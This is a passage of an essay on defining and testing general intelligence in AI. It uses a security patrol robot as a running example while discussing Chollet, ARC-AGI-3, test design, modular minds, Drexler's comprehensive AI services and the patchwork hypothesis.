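### Learning new skills from little

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can raise it as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. His example is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It was also limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

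In simplified form, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the part of a good solution that the system contains before it starts learning. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the solution that neither training nor built-in knowledge supplies. Chollet averages the result over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the ones people value.

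Suppose two robots both learn to recognise a blocked fire door 90 per cent of the time. The first started with little relevant knowledge and saw a few examples (priors 0.1, experience 0.4, difficulty 0.5). The second came with a purpose-built door detector (priors 0.6, experience 0.2, difficulty 0.2). The first scores 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.9, four times as high as the second, which scores 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.225. These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure real ones exactly, because they depend on the same kind of incalculable complexity as Legg and Hutter's weights. Chollet therefore recommends comparing systems that have similar prior knowledge and counting how much practice each needs to reach the same level.

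A conventional patrol robot does badly on this account, however many components it has. Chollet distinguishes the *intelligent system* from the *skill programs* it produces. The robot on patrol is a collection of skill programs, and the engineers and their training software are the intelligent system that produced them. A language model that writes such programs, as Claude did in Project Fetch, is part of the intelligent system.

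Chollet also describes degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game has none, because it never faces a situation it hasn't accounted for. A classifier that recognises cats in new photographs has *local* generalisation, and so does the patrol robot's person detector, as long as people walk upright. *Broad* generalisation would let a robot enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. *Extreme* generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task, and in 2019 he knew of it only in humans and possibly some other animals.

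One objection to Chollet's account is that a guard who learned nothing new tonight would still be intelligent. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) makes this point about AI that has finished its training. A system that no longer learns has zero *current* efficiency at acquiring skills, but that doesn't mean it has zero intelligence. The objection seems fair for a robot whose components stop learning before they leave the factory. If the robot can already cope with a burst pipe, a buyer may not care whether it learns anything that night. But Chollet's account better explains why the buyer should not expect it to cope with the next surprise.

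Legg and Hutter raise a different doubt, about whether a measure of intelligence should count resources at all. They argue that a rat that could solve problems as well as a person would not be *more* intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against counting computing power, but it has less force against Chollet, who mainly counts information.

A newer proposal, by contrast, counts more factors. *A Matter of Time* (2026) divides a system's gain in competence by its total use of resources (data, energy, development and time), then multiplies the result by how well the system keeps itself in working order. A robot that learned quickly but failed to recharge would score lower. The conventional patrol robot would keep itself charged but still score low, because it learns so little.

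### Grades and human abilities

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that classifies AI systems by performance and breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the grades. A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each grade has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, which beat leading human Go players, is a narrow Virtuoso. The general-purpose systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the grade below "Competent".

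The racing drone Swift would belong near AlphaGo. The patrol robot is harder to place because its parts would get different grades. Its detector may find people in the dark better than most guards, but the robot has no ability in first aid. As a whole, it stays in the narrow column. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives a version of the grid in which "general" means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Adding detectors therefore cannot move the robot into the general column unless it can also learn new skills. Skilful driving would not help, because driving is physical.

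Like Legg and Hutter, Morris and colleagues grade what a system can do, not how it does it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the grid has only two categories of breadth. They propose five, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. That seems more useful for robots, because the original grid classes both the machine at the Kuala Lumpur bus terminal and a smoke alarm as "narrow", though the machine is plainly broader.

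*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test divides cognition into ten abilities, drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of how human mental abilities relate to one another. Each ability contributes up to 10 per cent to the score, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

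A conventional patrol robot would score a few points for vision and perhaps for speed. If engineers used a language model to coordinate its systems, its score would rise sharply because the model can read, write and calculate. The wheels and battery would add nothing. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the psychological theory also includes touch, awareness of one's own movement, and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out because they were defining digital intelligence. A robot could therefore get a full score even if it couldn't avoid falling down stairs.

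A simple average can also hide a severe weakness. A machine with perfect marks for nine abilities and zero for long-term memory would score 90 per cent, yet as a guard it might challenge the same night cleaner every evening because it could not remember earlier meetings. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance across all the abilities, because a severe weakness in one usually impairs the whole. It compares averages that penalise weak abilities to different degrees. The geometric mean multiplies the ten marks together and takes the tenth root, so this machine would score zero. That may be too harsh, but 90 per cent is surely too generous for a guard with no long-term memory.

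*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the DeepMind grid. It argues that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people, and it proposes a list of cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of definition and finds that both the psychological approach and Chollet's leave open whether a system counts as generally intelligent if it performs only when prompted. This matters for security robots because a robot that could handle any request, but never noticed a problem on its own, would not be doing a guard's job.

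### One scale or many

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think it is a mistake to rank machines and people on a single scale. They see general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and in their view nobody has a non-arbitrary way to list and weigh these kinds. If one formula gives a machine an intelligence score of 3.56, an equally plausible formula will give it a very different score.

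The toy case illustrates their point. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the generalist beat the two specialists by 0.525 to 0.375. If the weights are reversed, so that answering questions counts for 1/2 and following a wall for 1/8, the specialists win by 0.75 to 0.525, even though the machines are the same. Legg and Hutter would say that complexity fixes the weights, so nobody is free to reverse them. This is a serious answer, but it relies on the contested use of Occam's razor.

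Some comparisons give the same result for any set of positive weights. The composite of three perfect specialists, for example, always scores higher than the generalist because it does better in every environment. Comparisons between real machines and people are rarely this clear. A patrol robot can watch 12 cameras continuously, while a guard can tell a joke from a threat. Neither is better at everything, and asking which is more intelligent overall adds little to a list of what each can do.

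Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange" by human standards, combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make. They conclude that a bizarre failure does not prove a lack of general intelligence, just as falling for an optical illusion does not prove that a person lacks it. On this reasoning, the detector's failure to notice Marines in a cardboard box reveals a blind spot but does not settle how general the system was. Likewise, a good result on one kind of test does not justify assumptions about performance on others, even if the result would be impressive in a human.

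Chollet agrees that general intelligence is a matter of degree and always relative to some range of tasks. He still thinks it can be measured if one chooses the range first, and he proposes the tasks that matter to humans. For a security robot, it makes sense to choose the tasks that could come up at a guarded site and to report a separate result for each kind of task instead of one combined score.

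### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known attempt to test how quickly software learns in an unfamiliar environment. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to work out what counts as winning by pressing buttons and seeing what changes, and then win. Each game has at least six increasingly difficult levels.

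The score depends on how many actions a program takes compared with how many humans needed, which penalises a program that tries everything. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys, so that a player has to reason instead of relying on what it has read. The foundation also checks that the games differ from one another. Two games are probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

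Human testers could solve every environment, and in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. But a low score when a test first appears is poor evidence of how later models will do. Scores on the first version, from 2019, stayed low until 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to make progress.

By Chollet's criterion, a high score would be considerable evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar skills without much practice, at least in this type of game. If a model needed a particular memory system to learn well, the ability would belong to the two together, and a robot maker who bought only the model might get a much slower learner.

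Even a perfect score would not show what a robot can do, because the designers deliberately left out difficult perception and quick reflexes. The player sees the whole grid clearly, and nothing moves until it acts. It can think for as long as it likes, since only actions count, and some games have an undo button. A robot in a car park sees only part of the scene, and sees it poorly, while people walk around, and it cannot undo a collision with one of them.

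In other respects the games may be harder than the job. They exclude language and cultural knowledge, which a guard uses all the time to recognise a uniform, a wedding party or a sign saying the lift is broken. A robot directed by a language model could draw on much of this knowledge and have little need to infer the rules of its world from scratch.

Earlier versions of the test also show how puzzles can stop being new to a model. While checking Gemini 3 on older ARC puzzles, the foundation found that the model used the puzzles' number code for colours, although the prompt did not mention the code or the name of the test. The foundation concluded that the model's training data probably included a good deal of ARC material. A robot maker could similarly train a robot on a published set of security scenarios, by accident or on purpose, and the robot would look general until somebody changed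 the scenarios.

### A test plan for a security robot

A useful test gives the whole robot tasks that are new to it and to its makers. Somebody outside the company should choose the tasks and keep them secret. The engineers must not alter the software during the test, and any remote operator must be disconnected or at least record every intervention. Otherwise the test may measure the operator's general intelligence instead of the robot's.

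A person should also attempt each task by steering the same robot with the same cameras and tools, as the human participants did in Butter-Bench. If that person fails too, the problem is probably the robot's body or the task, so the robot's failure is weak evidence about its intelligence.

| Test | Example | What success would show | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new task stated in words | "Rain is coming. List the cars with open windows." | The robot can turn an instruction into a procedure that nobody wrote | Only that some step failed: language, vision or planning |
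| Known skills in a new order | "Tonight, call the guard first and say nothing until she arrives." | It can rearrange skills that it normally uses in a fixed sequence | The sequence is built in, if each skill still works alone |
| A missing component | Somebody unplugs the loudspeaker before a warning | It can pursue the purpose of the warning by other means, such as flashing its lights | Its warning consists of playing a file, whether or not anyone can hear it |
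| A changed site | A hospital entrance, where patients lie on trolleys and staff run | It can use what it learned about people in a different setting | Its idea of normal behaviour was tied to the car park |
| A reason to ask for help | The rule is to admit nobody after 23:00, and an ambulance crew arrives at 23:10 | It can detect that its instructions do not fit the situation | It applies a rule blindly or guesses |

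The details matter, because a prepared robot can pass several of these tests without being general.

To check that a task is new, the testers can use the foundation's check for similarity. Finding a trolley in front of a fire door and finding a bin there count as one task, since one short program could do both. A conventional robot may not be able to accept a task given as a sentence, so it would be fair to let a member of staff enter it through the robot's normal settings. If anybody has to write code or train a detector, the robot has failed.

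To test whether a robot can use its skills in a new order, testers should first check each skill separately. They should also include many skills, because with only four, engineers could prepare for all 24 possible orders in advance, creating a small version of Block's table. Ten skills have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so a robot that handles a random selection of the sensible ones is probably working them out.

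Engineers often write a fallback for a part that may break, so a robot that flashes its lights when its loudspeaker fails may be following another branch of its behavior tree. Following a prewritten fallback isn't evidence of general intelligence. Testers can check the software for fallbacks beforehand, or randomly choose which part to disable from a long list. The list should not include the brakes or the obstacle sensor while people are nearby.

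At the changed site, the robot and a newly hired guard should get the same preparation, such as a day to map the building or walk round it. The testers should then score navigation and judgment separately, because a robot could learn to avoid every trolley in a hospital and still raise an alarm for every patient lying on one.

The test of whether a robot asks for help needs a control, because a robot that asks about everything would pass every time and be unbearable to work with. In Butter-Bench, one model failed three runs because it asked too many questions. The test should therefore pair each doubtful case with a nearly identical one in which the instructions are clear, such as a man who arrives at 23:10 and wants to use the vending machine. Even a perfect result would be weak evidence of generality, because a narrow robot that is good at detecting unfamiliar situations could achieve it.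 It would be strong evidence that the robot is safer to use, which may matter more to the buyer.

Testers can also measure learning as Chollet suggests. They set a standard, such as nine correct responses out of ten, and count the demonstrations or corrections the robot needs to reach it. One robot might need a single sentence and another 400 labelled pictures, yet their final success rates could be identical.

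A robot that did well on every task would show only broad generalisation in Chollet's sense, because all the tasks belong to security work. Testing for anything more general would require tasks outside security, such as doing the car park's accounts.

### How many trials are enough

Thirty trials without a failure sound convincing. If the robot fails with probability p each time and the trials are independent, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)^30. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

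p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A robot that succeeds in all 30 trials could still have a failure rate as high as about 10 per cent. For a run without failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299 successes in a row, and lowering it to one in a thousand takes nearly 3,000. A single failure among the 30 trials raises the limit to about 15 per cent.

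Ten per cent is a lot for a fleet. If 100 robots each meet one unusual incident a month, they would mishandle up to ten a month, and one of those could involve the man with the head injury.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the robot will meet. Thirty attempts to find the same trolley show how reliably the robot finds that trolley, but they provide almost no evidence of how it would handle 30 different problems. Success at one kind of test also cannot make up for a shortage of trials in another. If the robot passes 30 trials of each of the five kinds, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 2 per cent for an even mixture of them, but still about 10 per cent for each kind.

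This makes a proper test expensive. Thirty trials of each kind require 150 different tasks. After the test, the manufacturer knows the tasks and can prepare for them, so a robot with updated software needs a new set.

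## Whether a collection of specialists can be generally intelligent

A test of this kind would show how one particular robot copes with new tasks. It would not settle whether a machine made only of specialists could ever pass. There is a simple argument that it could, because people are made in much the same way:

1. Human intelligence consists largely of specialised skills.
2. People nevertheless call it general.
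3. The same standard should apply to machines.
4. So a machine with enough specialists would be generally intelligent.

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) argues that AGI could be an "archipelago of experts", a system of millions of narrow modules with no shared principles and few connections. One module might diagnose eye diseases while another parses legal documents.

If human intelligence is largely, but not entirely, specialised skill, the remainder may be what lets people cope with new tasks. A machine could then copy all the specialised skills and still be narrow. It is easy to picture having enough specialists for a list of known tasks, but nobody can build a specialist for a task that nobody has thought of.

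### Minds made of smaller parts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known case that a mind needs no general-purpose core. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as many simple agents, none of which can think on its own. In his example, a child builds a tower of blocks through agents that can each do little alone. An agent called Builder calls on Add, which calls on Find, Get and Put.

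The patrol robot's behaviour tree has a similar structure, but it has nothing like the memory agents in Minsky's society. These agents record which others were active when the child solved a problem and can switch the same group on again later.

In one sense Minsky must be right. A single neuron cannot hold a conversation, so whatever general intelligence people have comes from parts that lack it. Narrow parts can therefore add up to a general whole. But this does little to show that a patrol robot could be generally intelligent, because its parts, unlike neurons, are finished products that engineers made for chosen jobs and connected in advance. The dispute is about whether parts of that kind could be enough.

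In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that some of the mind consists of fairly self-contained specialists, which he called modules. He thought perception and language depend on modules that work on their own kind of information and don't use most of what the person knows. In a visual illusion, for example, a person can measure two lines, find that they are equal, and still see one as longer.

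Fodor did not extend this to reasoning, because anything a person knows may be relevant to what they should believe. If a guard finds forty people in the car park at 23:10, she may relax because she heard on the radio that the nearby football match went to penalties. A module for detecting trespassers would have no access to the football results.

Defenders of *massive modularity* think that modules make up most or all of the mind, including reasoning. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) summarises an argument by Cosmides and Tooby, two of the best-known defenders, that evolution should have favoured specialised modules throughout the brain because it can change one without disturbing the others. Engineers like modular software for much the same reason. But an ability that helps with many activities at once would have evolutionary advantages too. Defenders also have to explain how the guard's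 mind gets from football to the car park.

Specialised parts can develop without anybody designing them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) finds brain-like modules in language models. It also cites an image network that learned to recognise both faces and objects and split by itself into a part for each. This is decent evidence that specialisation is useful to an intelligent system, but weaker evidence for a machine whose parts engineers built separately, because the modules inside one network develop together, along with the connections between them.

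Human abilities are also more correlated than one would expect of unrelated specialists, so people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. The standard psychological model, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* describes it, groups dozens of narrow abilities under a few broad ones, such as memory and reasoning, with a single general factor at the top.

The general factor is a pattern in test scores and may not correspond to any one mechanism. Suppose one robot maker buys the best available camera, microphone and motors, and another buys the cheapest of each. The first maker's robots will do better on every test, and a statistician will find a general factor that comes entirely from the difference in budget.

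The pattern can also weaken. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes Krakauer's analysis of 39 AI models on 14 benchmarks. One factor accounted for as much as 92 per cent of the variation in their scores up to early 2024, but this fell to about 64 per cent as models specialised for reasoning appeared. The paper concludes that AI is becoming more specialised instead of more general. The percentages alone don't show this, since every model could have improved at everything at different rates. But Krakauer also found a trade-off between gains in reasoning and performance on benchmarks that test execution.

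### Experts who cannot transfer their skills

Kilov relies more on experiments in which people fail to use what they know than on theories of the brain. In the most famous of these, in 1980, Gick and Holyoak asked people how to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

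Participants first read about a general attacking a fortress. The roads to it were mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so he split his army into small groups that arrived from all sides at once. The medical problem has the same kind of solution. Kilov reports that only 3 of 15 people found it when the story appeared as part of a memory task and nobody mentioned that it might help, and perhaps only one of them had noticed the connection. In another experiment without a hint, 35 to 43 per cent succeeded. When the researchers told participants to use the story as a hint, all of them solved the problem in one experiment, and 76 per cent gave complete or partial solutions in another.

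The figure of 3 out of 15 is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent, so the two experiments without hints may not differ. The effect of the hint is harder to dismiss, and it is a bigger problem for Kilov than he acknowledges. A one-sentence hint was enough for most people to apply an idea from warfare to medicine, but it would not help a person detector. The participants' main difficulty was realising that the story was relevant, and the experimenter did that for them, much as an orchestrator selects a component.

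A hint is not always enough. Students in another study learned to calculate how many plants would fill a garden in a particular pattern, then tried a problem about arranging a marching band that used the same mathematics. Only 50 to 68 per cent succeeded, even when the researchers told them exactly which numbers corresponded.

Experts often transfer their skills poorly too. Kilov cites research in which surgeons' skill at one procedure did not carry over even to closely related ones. In another study, surgeons' earlier practice on a virtual-reality trainer for keyhole surgery predicted their scores on it, but their years of surgical practice and the number of keyhole operations they had performed did not. This may be partly because the trainer imitated surgery poorly, especially since Kilov also cites evidence that simulator scores are a poor guide to how surgeons perform on patients.

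Expertise is narrow outside surgery too. Neurologists do badly at diagnosing heart cases, and radiologists, who search images for a living, are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowd. Expertise can even get in the way. When researchers changed the rules of bridge arbitrarily, the better players found it harder to adapt, and experienced accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law.

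Together, these studies make it quite plausible that much of human skill is specialised. But nearly all of them are about people who had already finished learning something, which limits how much they can support the rest of the argument.

### More with less

Kilov was replying to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), in which Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell deny that a collection of capabilities amounts to intelligence. A pocket calculator contains many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it cannot draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. They argue that a gifted mathematician is clearly not "just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". Mathematicians are often rather bad at calculating. They are intelligent because they do "more with less", explaining many things with a few reusable ideas.

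Their example is the inverse square law, which applies to gravity, electric forces and sound. In the open, doubling the distance from a source cuts the strength to a quarter. A guard who understood this would expect both the robot's warning and its lamp to be about a quarter as strong at 12 metres as at 6. A conventional robot would need an engineer to enter one rule for the loudspeaker and another for the lamp, and neither rule would help with anything else.

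Krakauer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and monkeys learned two sets of arbitrary pairings between symbols. Through trial and error, both species developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that let them infer which set applied. People could form the same pattern within minutes when given a spoken explanation, but monkeys needed laborious training. This contrast illustrates the difference between instructing a system and rebuilding it. The researchers wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated the equivalent in a language model.

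Kilov replies that this standard would disqualify most human thought. People usually solve new problems by adding knowledge about the subject, or doing "more with more". When experts seem flexible, they have often met so many variations that what looks new to an observer is familiar to them. He compares expertise to a corkscrew, whose shape makes it better than a pocketknife at opening wine and useless for almost anything else.

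He accepts that the inverse square law is a real case of reusing an idea, but suspects that scientists who seem to have a gift for such discoveries may just be lucky. He says that if 10,000 people each flip a coin 20 times, about ten will get at least 15 heads by chance. The expected number is actually about 207, which strengthens his point.

Still, he concedes that people sometimes carry an idea from one field to another. If so, human intelligence includes an ability that his collection of specialists lacks. People may use this ability rarely, but site owners want general intelligence precisely for rare events, such as a pipe bursting at night.

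Kilov also doesn't explain how a system would notice that it needed a specialist for an unforeseen task and then make one. Each module in his archipelago is already competent. A human surgeon had to learn to remove gall bladders, and with the same brain she could have learned to fly helicopters instead. Kilov's experiments show that finished skills transfer badly, but they provide little evidence about the human ability to acquire new ones.

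### What people mean by "general"

Some researchers would reject the argument's earlier assumption that human intelligence is general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. On this view, a machine could match every human ability and still not be generally intelligent.

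The same paper separates two meanings of "general" that people often confuse. An average educated person can be called general because they can already do many different things, while humans as a whole can be called general because they can specialise in almost anything, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. The paper objects to calling even this adaptability general, but the distinction shows a weakness in the argument for specialists. The evidence that human intelligence is specialised comes from skills people have already learned, whereas the main reason to call it general is that people can learn so many different skills. The argument therefore uses evidence about learned skills to draw a conclusion about the ability to learn, without acknowledging that step.

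*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. Requiring the ability to learn excludes narrow specialists. This captures the difference between a surgeon and a machine that can only remove gall bladders, though it could seem to settle the question by definition. The definition doesn't specify what the learner must be made of, so a suitable collection of parts could qualify.

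Judging people and machines by the same standard seems fair. If a neurologist who is hopeless with heart cases still counts as intelligent, one failure outside a machine's specialities should not disqualify it. But the neurologist could retrain as a cardiologist, and the standard would have to count that ability too. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, which counts only performance, it doesn't matter where the skills came from, but the machine still has to perform in environments its makers did not foresee.

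That leaves two ways a collection of specialists could be generally intelligent. It could be so large that it covers nearly every task, or it could include a way of making new specialists.

### Services that build other services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general AI could consist of many systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document, and together cover any task that people want done. He called this *comprehensive AI services*. The services would include developing new services, an ability Kilov's archipelago lacks.

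Drexler compares the services to tiles covering a floor, where each point on the floor is a possible task. If a tile covers the task, that service handles it. Otherwise, the task goes to a slower system that has learned how to train new services. If that fails, the task goes to a still slower and more expensive layer of automated AI research. He concludes that this arrangement would itself be general artificial intelligence, although no single agent would be in charge.

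In the car park, such a system might find that it had no service for recognising injuries, then collect suitable images, train a detector and install it on the robot. The detector would probably be ready too late to help the man with the head injury, but soon enough to help the next casualty.

A system that can build a specialist for any task may not be a specialist itself. Drexler expects the development work to break down into narrower jobs too, such as recommending a network design or selecting an algorithm. In Project Fetch, Claude wrote working robot software in minutes, which is some evidence that machines can do parts of this work. But Claude was by far the least narrow component in that experiment, so the result does not show that narrow AI systems could do the development.

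Drexler also points to human organisations, which achieve things beyond any individual by dividing up knowledge and labour. A chemical company's chemists, for example, do not need to understand its accounts. The comparison is weaker than it looks because chemists and accountants are all people, who can read a manual, call a colleague or help with manual work when something unexpected happens. A company is therefore evidence that generally intelligent parts can specialise, but not that narrow parts can together become generally intelligent.

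### Choosing the right specialist

A sceptic could accept that the collection is generally intelligent but attribute that intelligence to one component. Someone or something has to understand a new task well enough to divide it among suitable specialists. If the orchestrator does this, the specialists are only its tools. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raises this objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), where he says that combining modules to perform well on new tasks would probably require a broad understanding of the world.

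Drexler has a partial answer, because choosing a service may need only a simple comparison. A neural network can represent a task as a list of numbers, called a vector, and each service as another, so that suitable pairs point in similar directions. The system then computes

similarity = (q · k) / (|q| × |k|)

where q is the task's vector, k is the service's, q · k is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |q| and |k| are their lengths. It chooses the service with the highest result.

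Suppose the three entries stand for sight, speech and injury. The task "find out whether the man on the ground is hurt" might have the vector (1, 0, 1). A fall detector at (1, 0, 1) scores 1, the person detector at (1, 0, 0) scores about 0.71, and the loudspeaker at (0, 1, 0) scores 0. The comparison requires no understanding, and it is fast. Drexler cites a method, which the online retailer Alibaba used to recommend products, that finds the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

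He also describes a translation network with thousands of small "experts", in which one component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts came to specialise in different aspects of language, though no one had assigned these specialities.

In the same example, a robot without a fall detector would choose the person detector, the nearest match at 0.71, which would find the man but not detect his injuries. Engineers could set a minimum score, perhaps 0.9, and treat any lower match as a sign that a service is missing. But this works only if the network gives the task the right numbers. To do that for an unfamiliar task, the network must already have learned a good deal about similar ones, so the comparison relies on some understanding acquired in training, even though it seems to need none.

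A harder problem is that many tasks need a plan rather than a single matching specialist. A burst pipe, for example, calls for several services in the right order. Routing familiar tasks may well be simple, but breaking unfamiliar ones into parts still takes something close to general intelligence.

Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer could itself consist of narrower services. They would then disagree about how well such an overseer would compete with a unified system, and Ngo doubts it would do well. While writing his comments, he had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he cannot see how separate services for understanding and essay-writing would have shared that work. He also notes that people use the same faculties for most tasks, so combining services that need similar faculties would probably be more efficient.

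Ngo objects to requiring that humans specify each module's job and connections, not to modules themselves. His reason is that systems that learn their own internal structure already tended to do better in 2019. An intelligent machine might therefore contain many specialized modules, yet not be something an engineer could assemble from ready-made parts.

### The cost of adding parts

A collection that covers more tasks has more parts that have to work together. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, calls combining the parts the neglected half of the traditional plan for building general AI. Researchers spend their careers inventing components, assuming that somebody will eventually combine them. Clune expects this to be difficult because there are many possible combinations, a component that works well with some may fail with others, and nobody can easily find the fault in a machine with hundreds of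 opaque parts. The successful attempts he cites combined about six to thirteen components, while general intelligence might need dozens or hundreds.

The number of pairs of parts is a rough measure of how fast the problem grows. With n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six parts have 15, thirteen have 78 and a hundred have 4,950. If engineers took one day to test each pair, the six-part machine would take about two weeks and the hundred-part machine more than 13 years. They would still miss any fault that occurs only when three parts interact. If every part communicates only with the orchestrator, there are far fewer connections to check, but a change in one part can still affect what another receives.

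Clune's components are mostly ingredients of learning systems, such as methods of remembering or exploring, rather than finished skills like detecting people, but his point about integration probably applies to both. He prefers an algorithm that learns the parts and their combination together, as evolution did, though he grants that assembling the parts by hand might produce general intelligence first.

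Later progress has come more from learning than from assembling specialists. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, criticises the report for neglecting *foundation models*, large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Its author had understood the report to describe developers training a new model from scratch for each job. Drexler had even found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge, but language models now answer questions about both organic chemistry and financial management.

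This is stronger evidence against the forecast than against the idea. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, a retrospective on the report, still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services, and language models can provide some of those services. But the success of a system that relies on language models, like that of a robot directed by one, would not show what *narrow* parts can do.

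### The patchwork hypothesis

The same difficulty affects the most prominent recent version of the idea. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and their colleagues at Google DeepMind propose the *patchwork hypothesis*, that AGI may first appear in a group of cooperating AI agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. They expect the group's general intelligence to be mainly collective. Agents would pass each task to whichever agent had the best skills or tools for it, and would break up tasks that none could do alone.

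Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the group can do financial analysis although no single agent can.

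One reason to expect such groups is economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough, and specialised agents multiply. Shared communication standards make these agents easier to find and combine. General intelligence could then build up slowly, or appear suddenly after somebody introduced a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator if agents could find one another and buy the skills they lacked. Such a group might go unrecognised, which the researchers regard as a serious risk.

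This is a plausible forecast about networks of agents, but the financial report is weak evidence for it. Financial analysis is a familiar task, so completing it does not show that the group can handle a new one. The agents may also differ more in their tools than in their intelligence. If all four run on the same language model, which the hypothesis allows, Agent A might be able to write the report by itself if it had a search engine and permission to run code.

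A better demonstration would give one agent all the tools and as much computing time as the group, then compare the two on tasks new to both. If the group still did much better across many kinds of task, cooperation would explain part of the difference. Tomašev and colleagues propose a related sign of patchwork AGI, which is that a network routinely solves problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects.

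### A robot with six narrow parts

The agents in the financial example fall short of AGI, but they are less narrow than a person detector. Agent C may specialise in filings, but if it runs on a language model, Agent A can also prompt it to assess whether a footnote looks suspicious. Developers don't have to build a new connection for that request, because the agents exchange ordinary language.

The parts of a conventional patrol robot exchange bounding boxes, coordinates and file numbers. The table shows what six of these parts could contribute if a pipe burst on the upper level.

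| Part | What it takes in | What it puts out | Use for a burst pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector | Camera images | Boxes labelled "person" | None, unless somebody is standing in the water |
| Tracker | Boxes | Numbered people | None |
| Position estimator | Laser scans and wheel counts | Coordinates | The location of the leak, once something else has detected it |
| Route planner | A map and a destination | A path | A way round the water, if somebody marks it on the map |
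| Motor control | A path | Wheel speeds | Driving there |
| Recorded speech | A file number | Sound | A warning, if anyone recorded one about water |

Several of the robot's six parts would be useful to a person dealing with the leak. But the route planner cannot query the detector about whether the shiny patch ahead is water, since the detector does not take queries and has no label for water. Rearranging the parts or choosing between them faster would not help. The robot also cannot obtain a seventh part, whereas an agent in a patchwork could look for another agent or pay for its services.

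The argument for specialists therefore does not apply to this robot. Kilov's view involves millions of specialists, and the robot has only six. The robot also lacks a part that develops other parts, which Drexler's version requires, and parts that can take on work for one another, which the patchwork requires.

The robot could be part of a more general system if it were connected to a network of agents. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a patchwork of agents AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired humans for physical work but set its own objectives and coordinated the job. A patrol robot could do some of that physical work. An agent investigating a fall in water pressure might send it to photograph the upper level, then call a plumber. To an onlooker, the robot would appear to have found a leak and dealt with it sensibly, but it would have supplied only the wheels and the camera. If the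 connection failed, the car park would be left with only the six parts listed in the table.

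## How composite robots fail where their parts meet

A patrol robot can fail even when each of its six parts does its own job well, because each part relies on results from the others. Engineers may test the detector on pictures and the planner on maps, but on patrol the planner uses the detector's latest output, even when that output is wrong.

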